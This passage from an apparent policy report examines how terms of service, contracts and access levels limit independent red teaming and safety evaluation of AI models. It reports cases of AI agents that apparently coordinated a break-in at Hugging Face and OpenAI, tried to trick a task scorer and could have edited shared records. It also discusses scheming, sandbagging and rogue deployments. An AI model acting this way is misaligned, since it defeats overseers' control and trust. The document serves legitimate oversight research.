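Controlled studies with real people can supply some of the missing evidence. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be at risk or the chatbot replied inappropriately. That supervision made the trial acceptable, but it also means the results can't show what would have happened to those people without it.

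Evaluators could use such trials to check their simulations by giving simulated patients the same symptoms and histories as consenting participants, then comparing what each group wrote and how the chatbot replied. For teenagers, they could start with conversations about school or friendships. If the simulated teenagers were unlike the real ones even in those conversations, evaluators would have very little reason to trust a good score in a simulated crisis.

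## Terms of service and researchers without an agreement

A researcher who poses as a teenager to see how ChatGPT answers questions about self-harm usually needs an account, which requires accepting a standard contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, require accurate information at registration, so she breaks the contract by entering a false age. Her questions may also break it, because the terms require her to follow a usage policy that forbids certain topics and methods.

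Researchers without their own contract with a developer have to work under terms the developer wrote for ordinary customers, while evaluators who have one can negotiate exceptions before they start.

### What the contracts forbid

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five companies banned illegal uses, incitement to violence and content that endangers children. Only Anthropic and OpenAI specifically banned developing weapons, and only xAI had no specific clause on content about bullying, suicide or eating disorders. Anthropic's lists were the longest, while Google's and DeepSeek's were short and fairly vague.

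These bans generally apply whatever the user's reason. To test whether a chatbot gives out suicide methods, a researcher normally has to ask for them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of late November 2026, gives "soliciting methods" as an example of prohibited use. The policy also bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An evaluator who wants to know whether such a system misreads one ethnic group more often than another could argue that this is a safety reason, but she would be relying on her own interpretation of the exception.

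All five companies also banned abuse of their platforms, which often included getting past safeguards. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit red teaming, however important it is. Google may make exceptions on educational or scientific grounds, among others, under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Google's general terms ban jailbreaking outside authorised testing programmes, according to the *Google Terms of Service* page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such contracts.

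| Developer and terms | Getting past safeguards | Training models on outputs | How to get permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: terms of January 2026, usage policies of November 2026 | Banned, as is "unsolicited safety testing" | Banned for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners |
| Anthropic: consumer terms of October 2025, usage policy as of November 2026 | Banned without prior authorisation | Banned without prior authorisation | Ask Anthropic |
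| Google: terms and policy as of 2026 | Banned outside authorised safety and bug-testing programmes | Banned for other companies' models | Join a testing programme, or hope for an exception |

OpenAI's wording is the most restrictive for independent evaluators. Its *Usage policies* already banned "unsolicited safety testing" in early October 2025, and the ban remains in *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November. The new version also permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", but it does so in a passage about training rival models and doesn't explain how evaluation differs from safety testing. A study of how often ChatGPT gets drug doses wrong could count as either. Researchers can't avoid the rules on safeguards by switching to the API, because OpenAI's 2025 business agreement also bans bypassing "safety mitigations".

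Anthropic's policy could affect tests of other companies' models too. Researchers often automate red teaming by having one model write attacks on another. Anthropic forbids customers from bypassing the guardrails of other services, so a researcher who has Claude write jailbreaks for a rival's chatbot could lose her Claude account.

Rules on automation limit researchers' ability to test consumer chatbots at scale. OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit extracting output automatically, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) generally prohibit using scripts without an API key. *Testing the Black Box* notes that websites enforce such rules with CAPTCHAs, bot detection and device fingerprinting. A researcher who wanted to hold 1,000 conversations of ten messages each with a consumer chatbot would spend about 167 hours typing, at a minute per message. A script could send the same messages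 through the API much faster, but she would no longer be testing the product that customers use.

Both companies also ban reverse engineering, except where the law protects it. OpenAI now forbids attempts to extract a model's "protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards. That reasoning would be very useful to an evaluator who suspects that a model's stated reasons differ from its actual ones.

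Bans on building competing models also affect safety research, because evaluation data can serve as training data. OpenAI's policy applies even when someone later uses an evaluation's outputs to train a substitute for its models. A researcher might publish 5,000 of ChatGPT's answers, with a safety score for each, so that others can check her work. If a rival of OpenAI then trains a model on them, it is unclear whether she has broken the rule against supplying training material. She could avoid the risk by publishing only average scores, but others would be unable to check them.

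### Bans on publishing benchmarks

Some software licences let a customer test a product but not publish the results. The practice dates from the early 1980s, when David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published comparisons of database systems in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle then banned its customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent. Other database companies adopted similar terms, now known as DeWitt clauses. Vendors argue that an incompetent tester can make a good product look slow, but the clauses also let them block the results of well-run tests.

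OpenAI expressly permits benchmarking, although its permission does not mention publication. Other AI companies have had terms that could discourage people from using or publishing what they find. According to Longpre and colleagues, the licence for Llama 2, a downloadable Meta model, ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of intellectual-property litigation. Anthropic forbids consumers to use its services for conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover a researcher who publishes an accurate but embarrassing result. A court might well reject that reading, but Anthropic could close the researcher's account without a court's approval.

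### Suspensions, lawsuits and prosecutions

Losing an account is the penalty AI researchers have actually faced. By 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge how many suspensions were justified.

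A suspended researcher may also lose the access she needs for her other projects. Repeated suspensions without refunds can cost hundreds of dollars, and a company may block her credit card and email address to stop her from opening another account. A suspension for jailbreaking Gemini can affect every Google service on the same account, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Terms of Service*. A researcher who tests Gemini from her main account could therefore lose her email.

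A developer could also sue a researcher for breach of contract. Researchers fear this, but in the closest AI example that Longpre and colleagues describe, the developer was the defendant. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, and in 2024 OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI's argument indicates how a company might describe red teaming in court.

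The fear comes partly from social media research, where companies have sent researchers cease-and-desist letters. In 2023 more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because Elon Musk might sue them, according to a news report that Longpre and colleagues cite.

A few hundred forbidden prompts would probably cause a developer little financial loss, but a lawsuit could still be ruinous for an individual. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover the company's losses from a breach, including reasonable legal fees. The same terms cap Anthropic's liability to a user at $100 or the user's payments over the previous six months, whichever is greater. Courts may not enforce such terms in full, but few academics would want to pay the legal fees to contest them.

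Prosecution is less likely, since breaking a website's terms is probably not a federal crime by itself. The AI cases that Longpre and colleagues describe involve suspensions, not criminal charges. The risk of prosecution becomes serious when the output is illegal to create, and a developer can't remove that risk with any promise.

### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily protect independent researchers. They compared the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. Some already had safe harbours, but these generally covered only traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to an account. Researchers who got a chatbot to produce hate speech or dangerous advice had no such protection. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith,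 so even security researchers couldn't be sure they were protected.

The companies revealed little about how they enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and the team found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Two companies, Cohere and OpenAI, went further than the others in protecting research. Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks but made no explicit legal promise, according to a summary some of the team wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, but exactly what this covered remained unclear.

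The proposal has two parts. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would waive the terms that prohibit testing, treat the research as authorised under anti-hacking law, and promise not to sue. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue does little good if the company suspends their accounts halfway through a study.

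In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. They would test only permitted systems and avoid disrupting them. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. That finding came from the same review of seven companies as the 2024 result, so it does not independently confirm that result or show that nothing had changed by 2025.

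Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 mention a way to appeal suspensions, which Longpre and colleagues did not find in 2024. It has become harder to tell whether researchers can rely on OpenAI's 2024 promise of a safe harbour, because OpenAI later banned unsolicited safety testing and its usage policies don't mention the promise.

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum, modelled on academic software licences, that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. The addendum would make the contract much clearer, but it would suit universities, which have ethics boards, better than journalists and independent researchers. It would also need a matching technical change, because software that detects jailbreaks may suspend a researcher's account before anyone checks which contract she has.

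### Access programmes and restricted releases

Researchers can ask developers for permission, but the existing arrangements may not cover the tests they want to run. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program adjust safeguards for approved users whose legitimate work would otherwise be blocked, such as a security specialist testing a client's network. The programs do not seem mainly intended to let outsiders test Claude itself, and Anthropic's usage policy separately requires authorisation for jailbreaking. OpenAI's exceptions apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions, so a tester who discovers an unexpected problem may need new permission to investigate it.

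In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that researcher access programmes often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected. Researchers also had a strong impression that it helped to know someone at OpenAI. That impression is weak evidence of favouritism, but any company that chooses its own testers has a reason to prefer sympathetic ones. Critics, journalists and academics without connections are the most likely to miss out. Anthropic also limits its services to supported countries, which excludes many researchers who might test Claude in languages its own staff don't speak.

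Restricted releases, such as that of Mythos 5, exclude even more people. A researcher with an ordinary account could look for ways past the safeguards of Fable 5, its public counterpart, at the risk of losing the account. She couldn't see what the model would do without those safeguards. Selected customers could, but they were using the model for their own work and may not have had time to check whether it deceived its users.

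Developers have good reason to let fewer people use a more dangerous model, but doing so also leaves fewer people who might find its flaws. A developer that restricts a release should therefore at least give access to some testers whose job is to look for flaws.

The November 2026 policy could also restrict platforms that give evaluators access, because OpenAI now requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. The requirement would presumably cover public websites where visitors compare chatbots from different companies. It could also cover a university that shares its access with outside researchers, as Longpre and colleagues suggest universities should.

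### Telling researchers from attackers

Developers have good reasons for their terms. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it revokes access when it detects a possible attempt to use its tools to plan or carry out violence. It also argues that a model trained on its outputs may acquire dangerous abilities without the corresponding safeguards. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse, and treats attempts to bypass safety protections as a warning sign.

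A reviewer can't tell from a prompt why someone wrote it. A researcher and a poisoner might both disguise a request for a poison recipe as part of a novel, and the poisoner might claim to be a researcher. If the company waited for proof of intent before acting, the poisoner might already have the recipe.

This is a strong argument for letting developers block answers and suspend accounts quickly, but a much weaker one for letting them keep the right to sue people who test responsibly. The legal safe harbour depends on how researchers behave, so nobody has to identify them in advance. It would not protect someone who never reports a flaw or who copies other users' data.

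A dishonest researcher might get around a good-faith requirement by reporting one jailbreak and selling another. But if the developer never found out, it probably wouldn't have sued without the promise either. Developers would therefore give up little by making the promise, provided that someone else can decide whether a researcher kept to the conditions. If the developer alone decides, it can withdraw the protection when the results are embarrassing.

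The technical safe harbour is harder to provide. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for jailbreaking in a week, and 100 of them belong to researchers. If all the researchers appeal, and 5 per cent of the other users falsely claim to be researchers, 495 of the 595 appeals will be false. Accepting a false appeal would restore an attacker's account, so staff would need better evidence than the users' own word.

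Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities and nonprofits could vouch for researchers beforehand, so that an AI company could recognise an approved researcher immediately. Each university or nonprofit would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan played a similar role in social media research, acting as an intermediary for access to Meta's user data.

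However, a company that can recognise researchers can also treat them differently. It could fix only the responses to prompts they try, or give them a more cautious version of the model, so their results would no longer show what ordinary users get. Reviewing accounts after a suspension avoids this problem, because the researcher tests the product as any customer would, but the suspension can interrupt her study for weeks. A sensible compromise would require advance approval for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, and rely on fast, independently reviewed appeals for the rest.

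Researchers also point out that attackers don't obey contracts, so a ban on testing discourages careful people from looking for the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Developers can fairly answer that suspending accounts slows attackers down even if contract terms don't deter them. But a company could keep the power to suspend accounts and still promise in writing not to sue researchers.

### Whether open models reduce the problem

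Researchers can avoid many of these restrictions, including account suspensions, by testing models with open weights, which anyone can download. Longpre and colleagues found that much independent research used Meta's Llama models for this reason. Researchers can also inspect these models' internals, and a downloaded model won't change halfway through a study. A licence may still impose conditions, and Meta reserved the right to revoke access even to Llama 2, but in practice it would be much harder to stop researchers from using a model they had downloaded.

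Open models are therefore useful for developing attacks and studying why safeguards fail, but less useful for judging someone else's product. A commercial chatbot's refusal may come from the model, a filter on the user's message or the interface, and a downloaded model reproduces at most one of these. If a jailbreak works on Llama, a researcher has reason to suspect that it will also work on ChatGPT, but she can't test this without sending ChatGPT a prompt that its terms forbid.

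## Negotiated agreements: access, time and the right to publish

A contract with a developer can give an evaluator permission to send prompts that the developer's terms of service forbid. It may also let her test a model before its release, try a version without safeguards and read some of the developer's own results. In return, she accepts limits on what she examines, how long she takes and what she publishes. Outsiders can't lawfully test an unreleased model without its developer's agreement, so these limits largely determine what the public can learn about a model before its release.

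### Clauses that limit the tests

Suppose a nonprofit agrees to test a new coding agent in the month before its release. The nonprofit and the developer first have to agree on which version it will test. A model can change significantly in its last 20 business days before release, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With an early version, the nonprofit could start sooner, but it couldn't find flaws introduced in the final round of training.

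Testing only the final version can also hide problems. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model, whose rate of mentioning that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. They also warn that a model may visibly scheme (appear to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal) in the middle of training but show no sign of it by the end. An evaluator who also had earlier versions could see behaviour that one with only the finished model might miss.

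The agreed access level also affects what the nonprofit can detect. If the agent fails a hacking task on purpose, its reasoning might show this, but the nonprofit will probably miss it if it sees only the agent's answers.

With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually lack the time to build new tools or repeat tests that went wrong. The nonprofit might therefore miss an ability that the agent shows only with better tools.

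The agreement may also forbid certain methods. A developer might let the nonprofit attack a copy of its monitoring system but not the live one, because a mock attack could set off false alarms and disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling the testers' activity so that staff can filter out the false alarms. That would prevent disruption, but the test would not measure how quickly staff respond to an alarm they believe is real.

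Fear of liability can stop an evaluator from following up on a finding. If she discovers a password in the agent's log files, trying it might show that the agent could have reached the developer's most valuable secrets. But trying it might also break the contract or a computer-misuse law, so she may report the password and stop there. Charnock and colleagues propose a contractual safe harbour for good-faith work within the agreed scope. That would help her only if she could also extend the scope quickly.

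### Clauses that limit publication

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) limits whom a nonprofit evaluator can tell about its results. Suppose it tests three developers under separate NDAs and finds that all three rely on the same faulty monitoring method. It may be unable to tell the developers that they share a weakness, let alone warn a fourth developer or the public.

Ownership of the results affects what anyone can learn from them later. If the developer owns the transcripts and the nonprofit evaluator has to delete its copies, the evaluator can't rescore them when it discovers a mistake in its scoring. If it notices odd behavior in the next model, it also can't check whether the old one did the same thing. A neutral third party could hold the records in escrow, which would keep them from competitors but allow them to be re-examined.

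Developers often want to read a draft before publication. Their comments can correct factual errors, but they can also make a serious finding sound minor. One safeguard is to keep earlier versions public so readers can see what changed. METR (2026) published both its original review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and an updated one, and it recommends the original.

A developer with the right to redact a report can remove the explanation of a finding while leaving the finding itself. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Readers know what the agents did, but they can't judge whether OpenAI trains other models in a similar way.

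### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) sets out a taxonomy covering access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The taxonomy combines these into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

| Level | Main access to the model | Main information | A question it can answer |
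|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies, reasoning, training checkpoints, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, how the filters work | Does a refusal hide a dangerous ability? |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, sampling settings, log-probabilities, filter responses | How the developer ran its own tests and configured the model's tools | Can someone restore an ability that training suppressed? |
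| AL3 | Activations, gradients, the filters themselves | Full internal reports and transcripts, contents of the datasets | Does the model's internal state suggest that it knows an answer is false? |

AL1 is "black-box" access, meaning the evaluator sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal calculations. It gives more access than the name suggests because it includes a version of the model that was never trained to refuse requests. An evaluator restricted to the public product would not have that version.

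That version may still seem harmless if the developer has tried to train out a dangerous ability, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. An AL2 evaluator can fine-tune the model on related chemistry and see whether the ability returns. This test is especially useful when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

AL2 also includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce a given word. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of choosing a harmful option from a list, an evaluator who can only collect answers would have to ask about 300 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that choice at least once. Log-probabilities for the listed options could show the 1 per cent in a single answer. They are less helpful when the harm involves a long series of actions, because the model can carry it out in too many different ways.

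At AL3 the evaluator can examine activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. She can train a small program, called a probe, to tell apart the activation patterns for true and false statements. If the model then reports that it has finished a task and the probe classes the claim as false, she has reason to suspect a lie rather than a mistake. Probes make errors, so she would still want other evidence.

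The levels are most useful as a shared vocabulary. A developer can offer deeper access in some respects than in others, and deeper access helps little without time to use it. An evaluator who receives 500 pages of internal reports on Monday and must finish by Friday will probably not read most of them.

### What counts as appropriate access in the EU

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code names three standards that could qualify: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* matches these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and treats AL1 as the minimum. The researchers' interpretation is unofficial, and they acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement and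 that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

The code is most specific about time, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Developers have often given evaluators far less. Britain's AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The researchers found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 days.

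The code is much vaguer about depth of access. "Best practice" depends partly on what developers already accept, so they could keep the standard low by all offering little. One developer can also help raise it by giving outsiders deeper access, which makes it harder for the others to call such access impractical. As of January 2026, the researchers thought that developers could clearly provide AL2 access, but that nobody had yet tried full AL3 access on a closed commercial model.

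### METR's agreements with developers

METR has worked with developers long enough to show how the terms have changed. Its first joint evaluations, of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, were pilots done under NDAs while the group was still part of the Alignment Research Center. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, starting with the one on those pilots, and 12 of them came from partnerships with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing from them.

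For its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Lucas Sato, apparently a METR staff member, later wrote that the published report left out some details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said that none of this affected the conclusions, but readers couldn't check how firmly OpenAI had answered a given question.

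The agreement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, gave OpenAI more obvious control. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR concluded that the model posed a low risk of greatly accelerating AI research or of operating independently of people. That conclusion relied partly on assurances from OpenAI, for example that training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it had not verified them.

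Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed the conclusion. But an approval clause makes a favourable report less convincing even if nobody abuses the clause, because the public might never have seen an unfavourable one. Limited access also affected the scope. METR did not assess whether the model might sabotage work inside OpenAI more generally, partly because a convincing assessment might have required much deeper collaboration with the company.

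In 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The results formed part of METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May. For the report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received private information about how the companies used them. None of the four companies had to approve the report's text, according to Charnock and colleagues.

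METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the report's conclusions, which were both more worrying and more reassuring than those of earlier work. Agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR said it could put a limit on the risk without the caveats of earlier projects because its analysis was broad and its access was deep.

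| Work | What METR could examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's unverified assurances | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
| Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | Part of the live internal system, for three weeks | The public report left out some sensitive details |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | The best internal models at four developers, plus private information | No developer had to approve it |
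| OpenAI investigation, July and August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context from the Frontier Risk Report without marking each omission, so readers can't tell which arguments have lost some of their evidence.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search could easily miss agents that had helped plan the attack but carried out none of its steps. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set, which included every transcript that matched a simple search for the agents' shared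 message board.

The extra time led to at least one important correction. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of one of the agents' projects, but on their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. METR says the broader data greatly strengthened the report. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the data, but investigators shouldn't have to depend on the goodwill of the company they are investigating.

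OpenAI also set the dates the investigation would cover. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators were to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. Either way, the investigation did not cover the following week, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

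By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights over the computers that held the message board. OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, so the agents might have edited or deleted messages from the earlier period first. METR considered this unlikely but could not check because it had no transcripts from that week. A clause letting the investigators follow evidence beyond the agreed dates would have helped them find out.

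The investigators couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That was a reasonable emergency measure, but a commenter discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong saw no good reason to keep OpenAI's researchers away from the model permanently.

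OpenAI gave the investigators free access to another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help analyse the transcripts, and they used about $400,000 worth. Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so METR couldn't rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading. Using a competitor's model instead would presumably have been hard, because the investigators would have had to send it OpenAI's confidential transcripts.

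OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR stated at the top of the public version that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

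Another objection in the LessWrong discussion was that the report couldn't be called independent when OpenAI had so much editorial control over it. This is partly right, because METR edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR also admitted that its judgement calls in drafting reflected a wish to stay on good terms with developers and not deter them from inviting investigators in future. But OpenAI clearly did not use its rights to remove everything embarrassing, since the published report said that about 700 agents had joined the attack and described their attempts to trick the automated scorer for their tasks.

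OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment by METR and Redwood informed the company's own analysis. METR and Redwood did not see the report before it was published and did not check its claims, so this statement is not evidence that they confirmed OpenAI's account of why its safeguards failed.

### Agreements with government testers

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that the two companies have since given CAISI and the UK's AISI several versions of the filters that screen harmful conversations, along with the filters' scores, known weaknesses and design details. It cites this depth of access as an example of the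 state of the art.

Government bodies also run short of time. AISI had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows that even a well-funded state laboratory may have to work to a developer's release schedule. In 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1, and their report suggests that they could have reached clearer conclusions with more time.

Accounts of this access are much easier to find than the terms attached to it. An outsider would want to know whether a developer can block publication, whether the testers can demand another version of the model, and what they can do if they find something alarming just before release. Government testers may have their own reasons for secrecy, such as national security, so a contract that lets them publish doesn't guarantee that they will.

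### Proposals for evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments could solve some of these problems, because evaluators who already work inside a developer can ask for another transcript without negotiating another visit. Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators continuously examine how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents can access, and whether its models remain aligned during training. The evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A senior employee would be responsible for the developer's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body.

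Continuous inspection is normal in some other industries. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. AI developers have a particular reason to accept continuous inspection, because their models, tools and permissions change so quickly.

One-off visits are easier to arrange, but they leave gaps, and a developer that decides when to invite evaluators may pick a time when it expects a good result. Unannounced inspections, which are common in food safety, would avoid this, but they aren't possible when a tester has to wait two days for a security check and a company laptop.

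A permanent evaluator may become too friendly with the people she works beside. METR felt pressure to preserve a relationship after only six days on site, so this risk is worth taking seriously. Charnock et al. suggest rotating evaluators or having their colleagues outside the company check their findings. Rotation would be difficult at first, because few people can do the work and each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems.

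In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting an external team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's internal risk assessors. He proposed letting developers redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not remove findings just because they are unfavourable.

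Amodei's rule would be a clear improvement on OpenAI's right in August to redact almost anything non-public, but "commercially sensitive" is a broad category. OpenAI said it limited the reasoning extracts and removed the training context to protect its intellectual property, and Amodei's rule would probably have allowed both. The rule protects an evaluator's conclusions better than the evidence and explanations behind them. It would work better if the evaluator could also say whether each redaction affects her conclusions, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.

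They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block a report as long as the public is told the assessment's purpose and dates. Suppose developers host ten assessments, four find serious problems, and developers block three of those four reports. The public would read seven reports, only one of them describing serious problems, and would be badly misled if it didn't know that three were missing. Disclosure would at least give it reason to suspect the companies involved.

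### What developers had done by late 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's commitment by promising independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support and did not promise access.

OpenAI has hosted at least one further assessment. METR's *Updates* reports that one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found a number of new vulnerabilities. METR published the results on 22 October. The assessment covered part of OpenAI's ordinary safeguards as well as the aftermath of an accident. This is broadly what Altman promised, although the two assessors were visitors rather than a permanent team.

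Anthropic continued to send its risk reports to METR, which published reviews of two sections of the August report in October and November. METR also completed a second risk assessment exercise between August and October. None of this work amounts to the permanent team that Amodei described, and METR's list of publications up to late November does not include a report from such a team. The team could have started work without publishing anything, or could come from another organisation, so the list does not show whether Anthropic kept its promise.

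The clearest test will be whether outsiders can report regularly on matters they choose themselves, including when the results are bad.

### Security, secrets and unexpected findings

Developers have some reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR (2026) disclosed in August 2026 that a bug in its public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. METR had accidentally included some data from sensitive models in a database meant to exclude them. An independent researcher found the bug, and METR took the service offline. METR also reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

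The incident shows why a developer might refuse to send valuable data even to a careful nonprofit, but it is a weaker argument against letting the same people examine the data on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded work can be safer than remote work, because the developer can provide the computers, record what evaluators do and check what they take out. Security alone would therefore not justify a company's refusal both to send data out and to let evaluators in.

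Trade secrets are harder to protect in this way because an evaluator will remember what she learns. She may overhear a conversation about the next model or learn how engineers solve a difficult problem. Developers can seat her away from unrelated work and require a waiting period before she joins a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with strict enough rules, she might be less of a risk than an employee who can leave for a rival at once. But a long waiting period would make evaluators harder to recruit, so it should probably apply mainly to those who see the most valuable secrets.

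Evaluators can't list everything they will need in advance. An investigator reading one agent's transcript may discover that the agent copied a method from another system, which the agreement doesn't mention. If she needs a new contract to examine that system, she may lose weeks, and the developer will know what she suspects. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers give evaluators any further information they request, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells the evaluators what it is.

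That seems the right default, since it restricts what evaluators may share outside the company more than what they may see. Still, a developer could reasonably refuse to show the whole evaluation team the details of a weapons filter. It could instead let one vetted evaluator see them and report a general conclusion to her colleagues.

Legal exposure is the hardest of the three concerns, because an accurate finding may create it. If evaluators write that a monitoring system missed most of the attacks they tried, a customer who later suffers a loss may demand the evaluators' notes in court. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Evaluators can promise to tell the developer about such a demand and to ask the court to treat the notes as confidential, but the court may refuse.

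While assessments are voluntary, only developers that agree to them face this exposure. A company that never looks for the flaw avoids it, because it has no report to hand over. Requiring every large developer to host evaluators would remove that advantage. It would also give evaluators more freedom to publish unfavorable findings, because a developer that disliked their report couldn't stop inviting them.

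## Which designs and failure modes go unexamined

Most agreements between developers and outside evaluators cover general-purpose models that are on sale or soon will be. Outsiders rarely or never test some other systems that could do as much harm. Sometimes a law or contract prevents testing, but more often the developer has no duty to allow it, or nobody knows how to do it well.

### Where outside tests concentrate

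Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside testing as it stood in January 2026. Testers who received non-public information from developers mostly measured what a model could do and, increasingly, what it tended to do. They concentrated on biology, chemistry, hacking, nuclear weapons and deception. Academics and customers covered more subjects, but with ordinary access.

Testers reasonably started with dangers that could kill many people, but they seldom looked beyond the technology. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture, which would examine, for example, whether managers listen to an engineer who wants to delay a release. Outsiders also rarely saw how companies made safety decisions or used AI internally.

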